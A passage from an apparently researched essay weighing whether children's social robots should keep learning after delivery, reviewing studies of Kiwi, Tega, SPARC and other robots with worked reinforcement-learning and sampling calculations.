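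It is hard to tell which model FoloToy's Kumma bear was running by then. Futurism found that the web portal where customers choose the bear's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website still listed GPT-4o. According to a copy of the AFP story on LexisNexis, the website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. All three accounts may have been accurate on the day someone checked. They document a change in the models on offer, but none tested the bear with the same questions before and after, so the size and direction of any change in its behaviour are unknown. Parents can also use the portal to switch to a model other than the one the testers used.

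Even a careful research team can't always keep its software unchanged. During the month-long study by Scassellati and colleagues, an online software library that the robots relied on suddenly disappeared, so the researchers had to update the program while the robots were in people's homes. Antony and colleagues point out that companies have repeatedly discontinued robots that researchers depended on. A robot that needs somebody else's server stays unchanged only until the owner alters the server or shuts it down. Developers can avoid some of this by keeping their own copy of a model with public parameters, such as GPT-OSS.

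A robot that nobody could update would be worse, however. If FoloToy had been unable to change Kumma, the bears already in homes would have kept giving the same kind of answers. Supporters of freezing therefore need a rule about updates, and the sensible one is to treat each new model as a new robot and repeat the full set of tests, preferably with testers from outside the company.

It is unclear whether the makers of home robots sold in 2025 and 2026 retrain their models on recordings from households. A cybersecurity researcher who examined two toys for WSB-TV believed they were sending information to a remote system for storage, but a maker might use stored recordings to find faults without changing any parameters. Engineers at Miko's parent company told the station that they had designed the Miko Mini's model from scratch, but the broadcast did not establish what data they had used. The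 Cambridge psychologists who studied the talking toy Gabbo, quoted in The Week, want clearer privacy policies for such toys. It would be useful for those policies to state whether the maker retrains its models on recordings, because a robot that receives a model trained on last month's recordings is learning from children after delivery. The maker can at least test that model before releasing it, a chance nobody had with Kiwi on day 40.

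### What personalisation is worth

Another objection is that children lose something if the robot can't learn from them. Weighing this objection requires separating the benefit of adaptation from the benefit of learning in the field, which studies often combine. A robot adapts when it treats children differently from one another, and fixed rules can achieve this. Learning in the field is one way to adapt, and it has to do better than fixed rules to justify the loss of predictability.

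Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017), in *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, tested adaptation by putting a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, in each of two classrooms at a British primary school for two weeks. No experimenter was in the room during lessons. The 59 children, aged seven and eight, took turns sorting pictures with the robot in five-minute sessions. In one class, the robot used the child's name and friendly phrases, met the child's gaze, matched its speed and accuracy to the child's, and repeated a set of pictures when the child got 65% or fewer right. The robot in the other class did none of this.

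On a new topic, the Stone Age, the average score in the class with the personalised robot rose from 73.1% to 80.7%. In the other class it rose from 75.9% to 80.0%. The two classes therefore ended up less than one percentage point apart. The claim that personalisation helped rests on another measure, the normalised gain:

$$g = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score before}}$$

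The average share of the possible improvement that children achieved was 0.25 with the personalised robot and −0.38 with the other, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

The class had a negative gain even though its average score went up, possibly because the formula gives extra weight to drops by children who started near the top. The test had 24 pictures, so a child who got 23 right before and 20 right after has a gain of −3. One such child among the 24 measured would lower the class's average gain by 0.125. The final figures also leave out five of the class's 29 children. The negative gain may reflect a few strong pupils having a bad day more than any effect of the robot.

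A deeper weakness is that the study compared only two classes, each with its own teacher, so anything else that happened to one class looks like an effect of its robot. For example, spelling scores rose from 62% to 80% in the class with the personalised robot and fell from 65% to 53% in the other, though neither robot taught spelling. Baxter and colleagues cautiously suggest that the robot's benefits may have spread to other work. A difference between the teachers, the tests or the two weeks would explain the scores just as well, and might explain the Stone Age result too. The classes did not differ on times tables, which the children already knew.

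The personalised robot did not need to learn in the field to provide whatever benefit it had. A maker could have tested every rule it used before it entered the school.

Gao, Barendregt and colleagues, in *When robot personalisation does not help*, studied a robot that did learn on the spot, though with 24 adults in a laboratory. A humanoid robot called Pepper watched each person solve logic puzzles and offered one of four kinds of supportive remark, such as an explanation of the rules or a word of reassurance. It kept a weight $w_i$ for each kind and chose kind $i$ with probability

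$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i}{w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4} + \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the amount of exploration. A remark's weight grew when the person made good progress or said "thank you". For half the participants the robot ignored the weights and chose at random.

Both groups got faster. The average improvement was about 20% larger with random remarks, but with 12 people in each group a difference of that size could easily be chance. The learning robot had come to use certain remarks most often with each person, so the algorithm was working, but its users did no better.

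Gao and colleagues also conclude that people prefer variety, because the random robot's mix of remarks was closer to the preferences participants stated afterwards, but this comparison favours the random robot. If someone rates one kind of remark 5 out of 5 and the other three 4, the researchers' formula turns this into preferences of 31%, 23%, 23% and 23%, which is nearly an even mix. A robot that found the favourite and used it most of the time would score worse than one that had learned nothing. A sounder conclusion is that learning over three puzzles brought no visible benefit to adults. Children might react differently, and over weeks the robot would get far more feedback, although Akalin and Loutfi note that people training robots tend to give less feedback over time and more praise than criticism.

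To settle whether learning in the field helps children more than good fixed rules for adaptation, a study would have to compare robots of each kind with similar children over several weeks. Baxter and colleagues had no learning robot, Gao and colleagues compared theirs with random choice, and Scassellati and colleagues did not compare their robot with anything. There is some weak evidence that adaptation helps children, but these studies offer no evidence that learning in the field adds to that benefit.

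Learning might still help where designers can't say in advance what the robot should adapt to. Akalin and Loutfi argue that hand-written rules take a lot of work when users' needs keep changing, and that complex interactions are hard to capture in rules. ELLA, for instance, normally treated any child's turn as over after 1.5 seconds of silence. A learning robot might discover that one child needs three seconds. A fixed rule could lengthen the pause after every interruption, but only if a designer had thought of it. The strongest argument for learning is therefore that it could meet needs nobody foresaw, but those are also the cases where testers are least likely to foresee what the robot will learn.

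Fixed content also runs out. By the end of the month with the Jibo prototype, every child had reached the top level of one game and 86% had reached the top level of another. Scassellati and colleagues say their approach would not scale well to longer periods. Some parents noticed their children becoming less excited about ELLA within eight days as the format grew familiar. One girl asked for a story in which she was a black mermaid, but ELLA could not tell it, partly because its instructions ruled out putting the child in the story.

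More learning would not have solved that problem. A frozen language model could have written the mermaid story on request, but nobody would have read it first. The girl went without the story because stories had to be reviewed, and review takes a lot of time. At ELLA's rate of four stories per child per day, 10,000 homes would need 40,000 stories a day, or more than 650 hours of reading at a minute each. A shared library would need far less review. One story for every pairing of the study's 71 themes and 32 words would make 2,272 stories, and one parent pointed out that children of this age like to hear the same story again. The library would still have no mermaid story until somebody wrote one and somebody else checked it.

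## The case for learning among a few approved choices

A robot with a library of stories that people have already reviewed must still choose which one to tell a particular child. A frozen robot chooses by a rule written before delivery. On a slightly more permissive view, the robot may learn from the child which story, hint or game suits them best, provided it can only choose from a list that people have reviewed and can never add to it.

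The restriction is easy to build. Kiwi's difficulty learner produced a number from one to five, and the rest of the program turned that number into a game. However odd its estimates became, the learner could not produce a sixth level or an insulting remark. This guarantee doesn't depend on clean data or a well-chosen reward. It also holds during exploration, because even random choices come from the approved list.

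The approach suits robots with one job. Andriella and colleagues point out that a robot confined to one domain can focus on the relevant facts about a child, such as progress in reading, and can keep adapting over many encounters without leaving its task.

### What Kiwi could choose

Before Kiwi's games went into homes, early childhood educators commented on a prototype, a preschool class tried the next version, and Clabaugh and colleagues then adjusted the games for autistic children. In one game the child dragged moon rocks into a box, and the harder levels combined arithmetic with reasoning.

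The researchers also wrote the hints. If a child put too few energy crystals into a box, Kiwi could repeat the goal, suggest counting out loud, say that there were too few, or tell the child how many to add. The learner that chose among these hints had to make 40 estimates, in addition to the 50 for difficulty. Its reward favoured the least help that kept the child within five mistakes.

### Q-learning, step by step

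Kiwi revised its estimates by a rule called Q-learning, which Akalin and Loutfi found to be the most common form of reinforcement learning in social robotics. The robot keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$. When it takes action $a$, it receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. It then updates the number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

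The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one trial moves the estimate. The "max" term is the highest estimate in the new state and is used to predict how well the robot will do next. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much that prediction counts.

Suppose Kiwi picks level 3 for a game about sharing stars between two space pets, and its estimate for that choice is 1.0. The child makes two mistakes, so the reward is 3. The next game is a pattern puzzle, for which Kiwi's highest estimate is 2.0. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, values chosen here for illustration, the robot moves its old estimate a fifth of the way towards $3 + 0.5 \times 2.0 = 4.0$, from 1.0 to 1.6. If the child had made six mistakes, the reward would have been −3, and the estimate would have fallen to 0.4.

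The term for future rewards is useful when an action has delayed effects, as when a chess player gives up a piece now to win later. It couldn't help Kiwi because the program picked the next game at random, whatever level the child had just played. In the long run, the term therefore added the same amount to every level. If a hard game on Monday left a child reluctant on Tuesday, Kiwi could not learn to link the reluctance to the game.

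### Approved levels in a bad pattern

Because the future term makes no difference in the long run, anyone can work out on paper which level Kiwi should come to prefer. If a child stays within five mistakes with probability $p$ at level $c$, the robot earns on average

$$cp - c(1-p) = c(2p-1)$$

If a child succeeds 95% of the time at level 2 and 75% of the time at level 5, Kiwi earns an average of $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ per game at level 2 and $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ at level 5. Kiwi should therefore learn to choose level 5. Over 200 games, the child would fail about 50 times instead of 10, making at least six mistakes in each failed game.

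All of those games would have been on the approved list. Whether the pattern is harmful depends on the child, since a confident seven-year-old might enjoy the challenge and an anxious four-year-old might come to hate numbers. The reward includes nothing that distinguishes these children. Even the threshold of five mistakes came from an earlier study of other children, 31 typically developing preschoolers who used a robot tutor for a single session.

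The formula also shows that a level's average reward is negative if the child fails it more than half the time. If the child never fails level 1, that level earns 1 per game, and level 5 can beat it only if $5(2p-1) > 1$, which means $p > 0.6$. Levels 2 to 4 need an even higher success rate. So with accurate estimates, Kiwi would never prefer a level that such a child failed more than 40% of the time. A reviewer could have proved this before the first delivery, but only because the learner is so simple.

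If 40% is too high, the designers can change the reward. Suppose each failure subtracted three times the level. The average reward would become $c(4p-3)$, which for the child in the example is 0 at level 5 and 1.6 at level 2. The highest failure rate Kiwi could prefer would fall from 40% to 20%. But Kiwi would also avoid harder levels that might teach the child more. If the child could manage level 4 in 80% of games, the average reward there would be only 0.8, so Kiwi would stay at level 2. The people who approve the actions therefore need to approve the reward too, which requires a view on how much failure is good for a child.

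### Four trials for each choice

These calculations assume accurate estimates, but Kiwi had little data from which to make them. The children averaged 14.10 sessions and 13.27 games per session, or about 187 games in total. That is fewer than four trials for each of the 50 combinations of game and level. Elsewhere in the paper, Clabaugh and colleagues give an average of 302.5 games, or about six trials per combination. The child who played most reached 715 games, or about 14 trials per combination. The trials were probably spread unevenly, because a learner keeps repeating the levels it favours.

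Four trials per level can easily mislead. Suppose a robot tries levels 2 and 5 four times each with the child from the example and averages the results. It will rank level 2 higher about a quarter of the time, because two failures in four games at level 5 are enough to reverse the order. If eight identical children had one robot each, about six of the robots would push their child towards frequent failure. Someone who tested the robot in only one or two homes might never see the problem.

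Kiwi's choice of hints seemed to settle much faster than its choice of difficulty levels, after 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help instead of more than 100 games. This is surprising because the hint learner had 40 estimates to make and would have had only about one trial of each. The explanation may be that Clabaugh and colleagues judged settling by the average cumulative reward. If that is an average over all trials so far, it will flatten even when a robot chooses at random. On the difficulty learner's scale of −5 to 5, the tenth game can move such an average by a full point, but the hundredth can move it by only a tenth of a point. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that the robot has found the right level for a child.

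Kiwi's table treated difficulty levels as unrelated, even though a child who fails level 3 will probably fail level 4. Kiwi could have learned faster if its designers had linked the levels, but a misleading result at one level would then have affected the estimates for others.

### What happened to the children

Clabaugh and colleagues could measure the attention of seven children, who were engaged 65% of the time on average, with no upward or downward trend over the month. Children at lower levels tended to pay less attention, and the correlation was strong (0.84). However, differences between the children accounted for 91% of the variation in engagement, so the difficulty level could explain little of it. The reward didn't include engagement, so the learner could not have reacted to a child who was losing interest but still getting the answers right.

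Scores on a standard achievement test, where the average is about 100, rose by 7.0 points for numerical operations and 7.1 for mathematical reasoning. The study had no control group, and all the children were also in full-time education and therapy, so lessons elsewhere or familiarity with the test could explain much of the rise. The first two families received Kiwi before the researchers had finished its personalisation software, and their children also improved.

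### A robot that chose picture books

Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, made the comparison the Kiwi study lacked. They worked with 67 children aged four to six in the Boston area who were bilingual or learning English. Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear, told stories to 44 of them in six to eight weekly sessions at school. The robot learned what kind of book to choose for half of these children and followed a fixed curriculum for the other half. The remaining 23 children had no robot.

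The approved set was 81 published picture books selected by literacy experts. Tega explored with a probability of 0.7 in the first session, but the worst result of a bad choice was a story that was too hard, too easy or dull.

Tega had 20 states, each combining how the child had answered the robot's questions with how lively the child's face was. Its six actions were types of sentence, which differed in whether they had an unfamiliar word and whether their grammar was below, at or above the child's level. This made 120 estimates, one for each pairing of state and action. Tega could not rewrite a book, so it looked for one with a promising mix of sentences.

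The reward was the average of an engagement score and a learning score, on a scale from −100 to 100. If a child answered a question with a face in the second-lowest quarter of their usual range of liveliness, the engagement score was 50. If the child then retold the story using a phrase from it that contained an unfamiliar word and grammar at or above their level, the learning score was 100, and the reward was 75. Liveliness is a doubtful measure of enjoyment, since a frightened child can have a very lively face.

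The children then took a picture test on 25 unfamiliar words from the stories, where guessing would produce a 75% error rate. The error rate was 75% among children without a robot, 61% among those with the fixed curriculum and 51% among those whose robot had learned. Before the stories, all three groups had error rates of 74% or slightly higher. The difference between the two robot groups was larger than chance would usually produce ($p = 0.028$), so this is better evidence for learning in the field than any result from Kiwi.

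It is less clear that the learning algorithm produced the benefit. Tega also kept a list of the words each child had used and reassessed their grammar after every retelling. A robot without a learning algorithm could do both by following fixed rules, but Park and colleagues compared Tega only with a curriculum that was the same for every child. The algorithm also had few decisions to make. In every second session, all the children heard the same book, and the algorithm could choose only which of three written versions to tell.

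The learner had not settled on a policy either. It had about 423 pieces of data per child, or fewer than four for each estimate. Park and colleagues argue that it had still personalised, because the policies for different children had diverged. But the policies differed about as much as random ones would, so their differences are not evidence that they suited the children. For any two children, Tega's favourite kind of sentence matched in an average of 21% of states. Two robots that picked their favourites at random from six kinds would match in about 17% of states, and in more if ties counted as matches, as they did here.

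### When a robot should not yawn

Picture books are harmless at almost any moment, but the effect of other approved actions depends on timing. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, used the robot Tega to help preschoolers learn Spanish words from a tablet game, in up to seven short sessions over two months. The learning algorithm chose the robot's emotional reaction after each task. The robot could cheer "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", yawn and say "I'm tired", do nothing, or give one of four other reactions.

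The state combined the child's facial expression, their engagement, whether they had touched the tablet recently and whether their last answer was right. With 24 states and seven actions, the robot had 168 estimates to learn. It used SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that uses the estimate for the action the robot takes next instead of the highest estimate available. After seven sessions the policy had not settled.

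In the first session, the robot explored with a probability of 0.75. If it chose evenly among its seven reactions when exploring, exploration alone would have made it yawn after about one task in nine, including tasks the child had just got right.

Gordon and colleagues also compared children's faces in the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's prepared movements. Expressions became much less positive after the robot displayed sadness. A yawn made children less engaged but, oddly, more cheerful. Adults had designed all of these movements for children, yet the effects became clear only when the researchers measured them. Reviewers should therefore see how children react to each item before approving a list.

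In two months of use, the robot never detected a child in a lasting negative mood, so it learned least about the children with whom a mistake would matter most. Its estimates for that situation hardly changed, and with a very upset child it would have fallen back on its starting policy of mirroring the child's feelings. It might then have responded to distress by showing frustration.

The learning robot seemed to have some benefit. On a scale from −100 to 100, the expressions of children who used it became 7 points more positive between the first and last sessions, while those of children whose robot kept its starting policy fell by 18 points. However, each group had only nine children, and the groups did not differ clearly in either session alone. The learning robot's reward also included how positive the children's expressions were, measured by the same software.

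A safer design would have people approve pairs of state and action instead of actions alone. A reviewer could check all 168 pairs in an afternoon and reject those like a yawn after a correct answer. But no reviewer could check every sequence of reactions, because seven possible reactions to each of ten tasks give $7^{10}$, or more than 280 million, sequences. Some of those will be discouraging even if every pair in them is reasonable.

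### How few robots have learned for weeks

*Personalized Behaviour Models* (Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2022) compares 14 approaches to personalising robots and lists only four as having operated with the same person for more than a week. The classroom Nao and the Jibo prototype adapted by fixed rules, while Kiwi and the Spanish tutor used a learning algorithm. The count is incomplete because the survey concentrates on methods that could help in autism therapy and does not include the picture-book robot.

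Long studies are uncommon in the wider field too. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that 57% of studies had a single session and 36% had more than one, though some of those may have had only two. The rest did not report the number of sessions.

Newer work has done little to fill the gap. A project poster by Breazeal, Park and colleagues (2021), *Development, Deployment and Evaluation of Personalized Learning Companion Robots*, describes reading companions that used a layered form of reinforcement learning in classrooms and homes. It suggests that such work continued after the picture-book study, but as a progress poster it is weak evidence of what the robots learned. The storytelling robot in *ELLA* is more recent, but it did not retrain itself.

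*Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a use of exploration that seems safe by design. In a British primary school, children taught a small humanoid robot French words or grammar by telling it whether its answers were right. The robot began by guessing, but it had only 15 question-and-answer combinations to learn for the words and 18 for the grammar. Wrong guesses did no harm, because correcting them was the child's exercise. Children who taught the robot remembered more than children who practised alone on a tablet, especially in grammar. But each child had only one main session with the robot, so the study can't show how such a robot would behave over weeks.

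The evidence from robots that learned among approved choices for several weeks therefore comes mainly from learning data on 46 children: 15 who used Kiwi (Clabaugh and colleagues), 22 who used the picture-book robot (Park and colleagues) and nine who used the Spanish tutor (Gordon and colleagues).

### What a short list leaves out

A short list of approved choices makes a robot easier to study. *Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* points out that researchers comparing only a few conditions can assign them at random and get unbiased data, but that this becomes impractical when a robot has a very large number of possible actions.

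Limiting the choices also makes the robot less useful. Stolarz and colleagues note that small sets of states and actions often greatly reduce what a robot can do, and they list Kiwi and the Spanish tutor among the systems with such problems. Kiwi had no learned way to win back a bored child. One of the oldest children found even the hardest level too easy, and the learning system could only keep offering it.

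A longer list soon needs more data than is available. With 20 levels instead of five, Kiwi would have needed 200 estimates, and 187 games would have given it less than one trial for each. Reviewers could have approved 20 levels without much trouble, so in this case the number of games limited the list more than review time did.

*Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* proposes supplementing the limited data on each child with data from similar children. This would allow a longer list of approved choices, and the robot would need fewer guesses with a new child. But it requires a maker or a hospital to collect and link detailed records of many children. It would also make the robot's behaviour in one home depend partly on what happened in others.

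Open conversation has too many possible sentences to list. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{15}$ strings of five words, and even if nearly all are nonsense, nobody could read the rest.

A compromise is to approve kinds of reply and let a frozen language model supply the words. A hospital robot might learn whether to comfort an anxious child or explain the coming procedure, since an explanation is little help to a child who already knows what will happen. Reviewers could approve both options and check when each is suitable, but they would not have approved everything the model might say to comfort a child. Limiting what the child hears therefore requires checking the model's words before the robot speaks them.

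## The case for learning only under adult supervision

A teacher or parent who knows the child could do that checking. They would see each action before the robot takes it, along with what the robot has learned so far. They would only have to notice when an action is wrong for the moment, such as cheering at a bad time, whereas people who approve a list of actions beforehand have to imagine every situation in which one might do harm.

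*LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) argues that much of what good teachers and therapists know is hard to write down beforehand. Therapists' reactions, for example, depend so much on the particular client that they are hard to turn into general rules for a robot. The paper therefore recommends that experts teach the robot while it works with the people it is meant for. The expert finds out along the way what the robot does well and badly, and can start teaching again if circumstances change.

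### How SPARC works

One way to do this is SPARC, short for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) used it to teach a Nao robot to coach children through a touchscreen game about food chains. The child had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to the right food. The robot could move an animal towards its food as a hint, point something out, repeat the rules, encourage the child or congratulate them. It had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of animals and objects. Its input at each moment was 210 numbers, such as each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched the screen.

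At first the robot knows nothing, and the teacher controls it from a tablet. Suppose the mouse is running out of energy and she tells the robot to move it towards the wheat. On the tablet she can also mark what mattered to her decision, such as the mouse's energy. The robot then stores an example

$$(a,\; s',\; r)$$

where $a$ is the action, $s'$ holds only the numbers she marked, and $r$ is $+1$ for a good action.

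Twice a second, the robot compares the current state of the game with its stored examples. For each action, it finds the most similar example and uses that example to estimate how suitable the action is now. If the best action looks promising enough, the robot proposes it on the tablet.

The teacher can accept the robot's proposal, refuse it or choose another action. If she does nothing, the robot goes ahead after a short delay and the algorithm treats the proposal as accepted, so the robot learns from her silence as well as her corrections. A refusal produces a training example with $r = -1$. If she picks a different action, the robot learns from her choice and ignores its own proposal.

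Marking the relevant numbers lets the robot learn from few examples, because two moments in a game will hardly ever match on all 210 numbers, but many will match on the mouse's energy. The method also uses no random exploration, and the robot has no examples from which to propose an action that the teacher has never chosen.

### Seventy-five children and one teacher

Senft and colleagues tested SPARC with 75 children, aged 9.4 on average, at two primary schools in Plymouth. Each child played four rounds of the game in a single session. One group of 25 had a passive robot that only gave instructions, a second had a robot that was learning under supervision, and a third had an autonomous robot that used what the supervised robot had learned. The robot's only teacher was a psychology PhD student who didn't know how the algorithm worked or what the researchers hoped to find. She later became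 a co-author.

The robot learned from its teacher for a little over three hours in total. Without her, it used the same kinds of action with similar timing. For example, it waited about as long as she had before congratulating a child after an animal had eaten. But it used most actions either more often or less often than she had.

Children with either active robot, supervised or autonomous, found more of the correct pairs of animal and food than children with the passive one. *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, Senft's 2018 doctoral thesis, puts the improvement in the game measures at 10 to 30%. But the children did not learn more. On a test of the food web, they gained 12% of the possible improvement with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the autonomous one, differences small enough to be chance. Senft and colleagues also acknowledge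 that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well as the one the teacher produced.

The autonomous condition took place after learning had ended, so it is not evidence that a robot can safely continue learning by itself. The robot applied the policy from the supervised sessions, and a small program accepted each of its proposals in the teacher's place. The paper does not say outright that the robot had stopped storing examples, but nobody was correcting it any more. Because the condition tested a policy that an adult had taught and the researchers had then left alone, its results support freezing the policy at least as much as they support supervised learning.

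It leaves open what would happen if the robot kept learning after the adult left. SPARC would be badly suited to this. With nobody there to reject its proposals, the robot would carry out every one and store it as a good example, growing more confident in whatever it already tended to do.

The study also can't show how such a robot would change over weeks with one child, since it met 25 children once each during training. We don't know how much depended on this teacher either. Senft and colleagues note that different teachers could produce different robots, and they see this as an advantage because each robot would suit its users. It also means that parents whose children meet the robot at school have to rely on the judgement of the person who taught it.

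### What supervision asks of the adult

SPARC should need less of the teacher's attention as the robot improves, but the numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant across the 25 sessions.

According to a log of the first minute with the 23rd child, the robot proposed eight actions. The supervising adult accepted two, answered four by telling the robot to wait, and replaced the other two with hints of her own. She nearly always responded within three seconds. Once she stopped the robot from congratulating the child, then had it do so a moment later.

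Her diary suggests that habit was part of the reason. During the third session she cancelled everything to be safe. By the 13th she noticed that the robot was "often suggesting good things" but that she was "auto-skipping them". She said controlling the robot had become easy, though she still tended to refuse even valid proposals. Senft and colleagues mainly blame the frequency of the robot's proposals, which left her too little time to judge them.

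A teacher who refuses the robot's actions out of habit protects the child in the room but teaches the robot that good actions are bad. Approving out of habit would be more dangerous, because an unsuitable action would reach the child and then count as a good example. The study gives no evidence that this teacher approved actions out of habit, but the design makes it easy to do so because approving takes no effort.

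Even small lapses in supervision add up. At eight proposals a minute, half an hour a day with the robot requires 240 decisions. If one proposal in 20 is unsuitable and the adult misses one in ten of those, the robot will carry out about 1.2 unsuitable actions a day, or 34 in four weeks, and learn from each. A slower activity than this game would require fewer decisions, but a parent would probably also be less attentive than a researcher with a tablet and no other task.

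Parents may want a robot so that they can do something else. The families in *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* had a robot that talked children through the morning routine and asked about their day at school. Several parents liked handing over some of these jobs, and one father mentioned making breakfast in the meantime. In about half of the ten families, the children mostly decided when to use the robot. In one family, neither the parent nor the child showed much interest in its main activities, so a SPARC robot in that home would have been met mostly with silence.

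The maker could reverse the default, so that the robot does nothing unless the adult approves. If the adult's attention lapsed, the child would then miss a hint or a joke instead of being exposed to something unsuitable. But the robot would stand idle whenever the adult was busy, and an adult who got tired of this might start approving everything. A mixed rule seems more practical, under which the robot could congratulate a child unless the adult objected, but would need approval before remarking on a child's fears. Somebody would have to sort the actions into these groups beforehand, so the adult would again be relying on an approved list.

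Attentive adults can also want something different from what the child wants. While testing the home robot, one father asked whether he could stop it from answering his daughter's homework questions, and she pleaded with him not to. During the week at home he insisted on the school activities, which his children said made using the robot feel like a chore. A robot that learned from his approvals would have learned to insist too. He may have been right about the homework, but the robot could not have told his good judgement from his preferences.

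Supervision also takes up adults' time, and schools are interested in robot tutors because teachers have too little time for individual children. While this robot was learning, it needed an adult for every child, and a second experimenter sat in the room as well. That is reasonable for three hours of training if the robot then works alone with a fixed policy, but if it keeps learning for months, the adult has to stay throughout.

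### Reading the day's conversations at night

An adult who can't watch the robot live can review its interactions afterwards. In the family-school study, researchers did this for all ten families, each of which had a Misty II robot for about a week. The main participants were aged 9 to 12. The robot used a commercial language model, and there is no sign that it retrained itself, so the study is evidence about reviewing a robot's conversations, not about learning in the field.

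Every night, a researcher checked the system logs and a spreadsheet where the family kept its schedule. If a child had mentioned a change of plan, the researcher could update the robot by hand. The researcher also checked the conversations to make sure the children were safe. The paper doesn't report what would have counted as unsafe or whether the researchers ever found anything. It therefore shows that a small team can read children's conversations every night, but not how much harm this catches.

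Some of what the children said would have been hard to judge. Early in the week, one child called the robot "my new best friend" and compared it to a sibling. A reviewer could have read this the same evening, but it might have been either ordinary affection for a new toy or the start of a dependence that would matter after six months. One father worried about this and asked what would happen if the robot stayed for a year and then left. A reviewer who reads the same child's conversations every night is well placed to notice such a change, and probably better placed than a supervisor who has three seconds to judge each action.

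Nightly review can't prevent what happens during the day, but with a learning robot it could prevent some of the consequences. The robot could gather data during the day without changing its policy, then show an adult its proposed changes in the evening, in words such as "start the star game at level 5 instead of level 3". The adult would have a few decisions to make instead of 240, and time to think about them. Nobody in the family-school study tried this, and it would be much harder with a neural network, whose changes are hard to put into words.

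The amount of reading depends on how much children use the robot, which the study doesn't report in minutes per day. If each child talked to it for 30 minutes a day, the researchers' four robots would have produced at most two hours of conversation a night to check. A maker with 1,000 homes would have 500 hours a night, and would need more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts to listen to it all. Reading transcripts is faster than listening, but even at three times the speed the maker would need about 21 people every night.

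The maker could read a random sample instead. At 5%, the work falls to 25 hours of recordings. But if one robot starts saying something harmful to one child every evening, the chance that the sample will include that home at least once in $n$ nights is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

which is about 30% after a week and 76% after four weeks. Nearly a quarter of such cases would still be undiscovered after a month. Random samples are better at finding faults that many robots share than one that a single robot has learned. Automated checking could pick out the suspicious conversations for people to read, if it can recognise them.

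Parents could review their own child's robot, which would spread the work across homes. But half an hour of reading every evening is a lot to ask, and the robot would be much less appealing if it took up as much of a parent's time as it freed.

### Who gets to listen

Reading the transcripts reduces the child's privacy. One father in the family-school study was pleased to discover that his daughter, who rarely talked to him about schoolwork, had told the robot how she did on a test. Several parents liked to listen from nearby to learn such things. The daughter may have spoken freely because she was not talking to her father. If she learns that he reads the transcripts, she may stop, and the adults reviewing them will then miss the conversations that mattered most.

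The researchers gave each robot a network separate from the family's own, supplied opaque tape to cover its camera, and told families what it recorded and when. These measures are sensible protection against outsiders and unwanted filming, but they don't limit what a reviewer sees. The conversations also went to the company that supplied the language model. The researchers accepted this partly because a better model would make fewer mistakes with children, and partly because they did not expect very sensitive conversations. That expectation is more reasonable for a week of conversations about school than for a year with a robot by a child's bed.

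An advantage of live supervision is that a parent in the room hears what the child says without anyone having to record it or send it anywhere. Families therefore face an awkward choice between having an adult present and having a stranger read the logs.

### The child as teacher

In the classroom study by Tarakli and colleagues, 58 children aged eight and nine supervised the robot. In one game, the robot had to match five English words for body parts to their French equivalents. In the other, it had to use words such as *la*, *un* or *les* to decide whether a noun was feminine, masculine or plural. After each answer, the child pressed a button for right or wrong, and the robot moved its estimate for that answer towards $+1$ or $-1$. The child's judgement replaced the kind of reward that engineers wrote for Kiwi.

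The children's feedback was correct 89% of the time for body parts and 74% of the time for grammar. If a child marks answers correctly with probability $p$, a right answer receives on average

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

and a wrong answer receives the same amount with a minus sign. That is 0.78 for body parts and 0.48 for grammar, so on average the robot got a clear push in the right direction. The push disappears when $p$ falls to one half, and below that the robot learns the wrong answers. In grammar the standard deviation between children was 29 percentage points, which suggests that some of them were near or below that level.

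The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random. Accidental errors partly cancel out, because a child who presses the wrong button will usually press the right one next time. But a child who believes that *la* is masculine will reward the same wrong answer every time, and the robot will learn the mistake and repeat it to the child as its own answer. A session had only 15 rounds for six such words, or two to three tries each, so even accidental errors had little chance to cancel out.

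Tarakli and colleagues took precautions against this. The class teachers had taught the material two days earlier, the children could press a button for help, and when a child marked an answer wrong, the robot went over the correct one with them. Two weeks later, children who had taught the robot scored 0.9 points above their starting level on body parts, while those who had practised on a tablet scored 1.7 points below theirs. According to the paper's abstract, the benefit was clearest in grammar, but the results show a reliable difference only for body parts. In the doctoral thesis *Teachable Robots for Education* (2025), which includes the same study, Tarakli says more cautiously that teaching the robot improved retention in some cases.

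A program can check a child's feedback on French nouns against the right answers, but it has no such answers to check against when a child teaches a robot how to behave. If a tired child marks a hard puzzle as "wrong" because she wants to stop, the robot will learn to avoid hard puzzles. The children who most need protection from a robot's mistakes are often the least able to give it reliable feedback, because they are young, upset or eager to please it.

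Richer feedback would give children more ways to mislead a robot. Tarakli's thesis also proposes a system that interprets the varied things children say when they teach, instead of relying on two buttons. Children would find this more natural, and they could teach the robot much more than whether *la* is feminine.

### Teaching it badly on purpose

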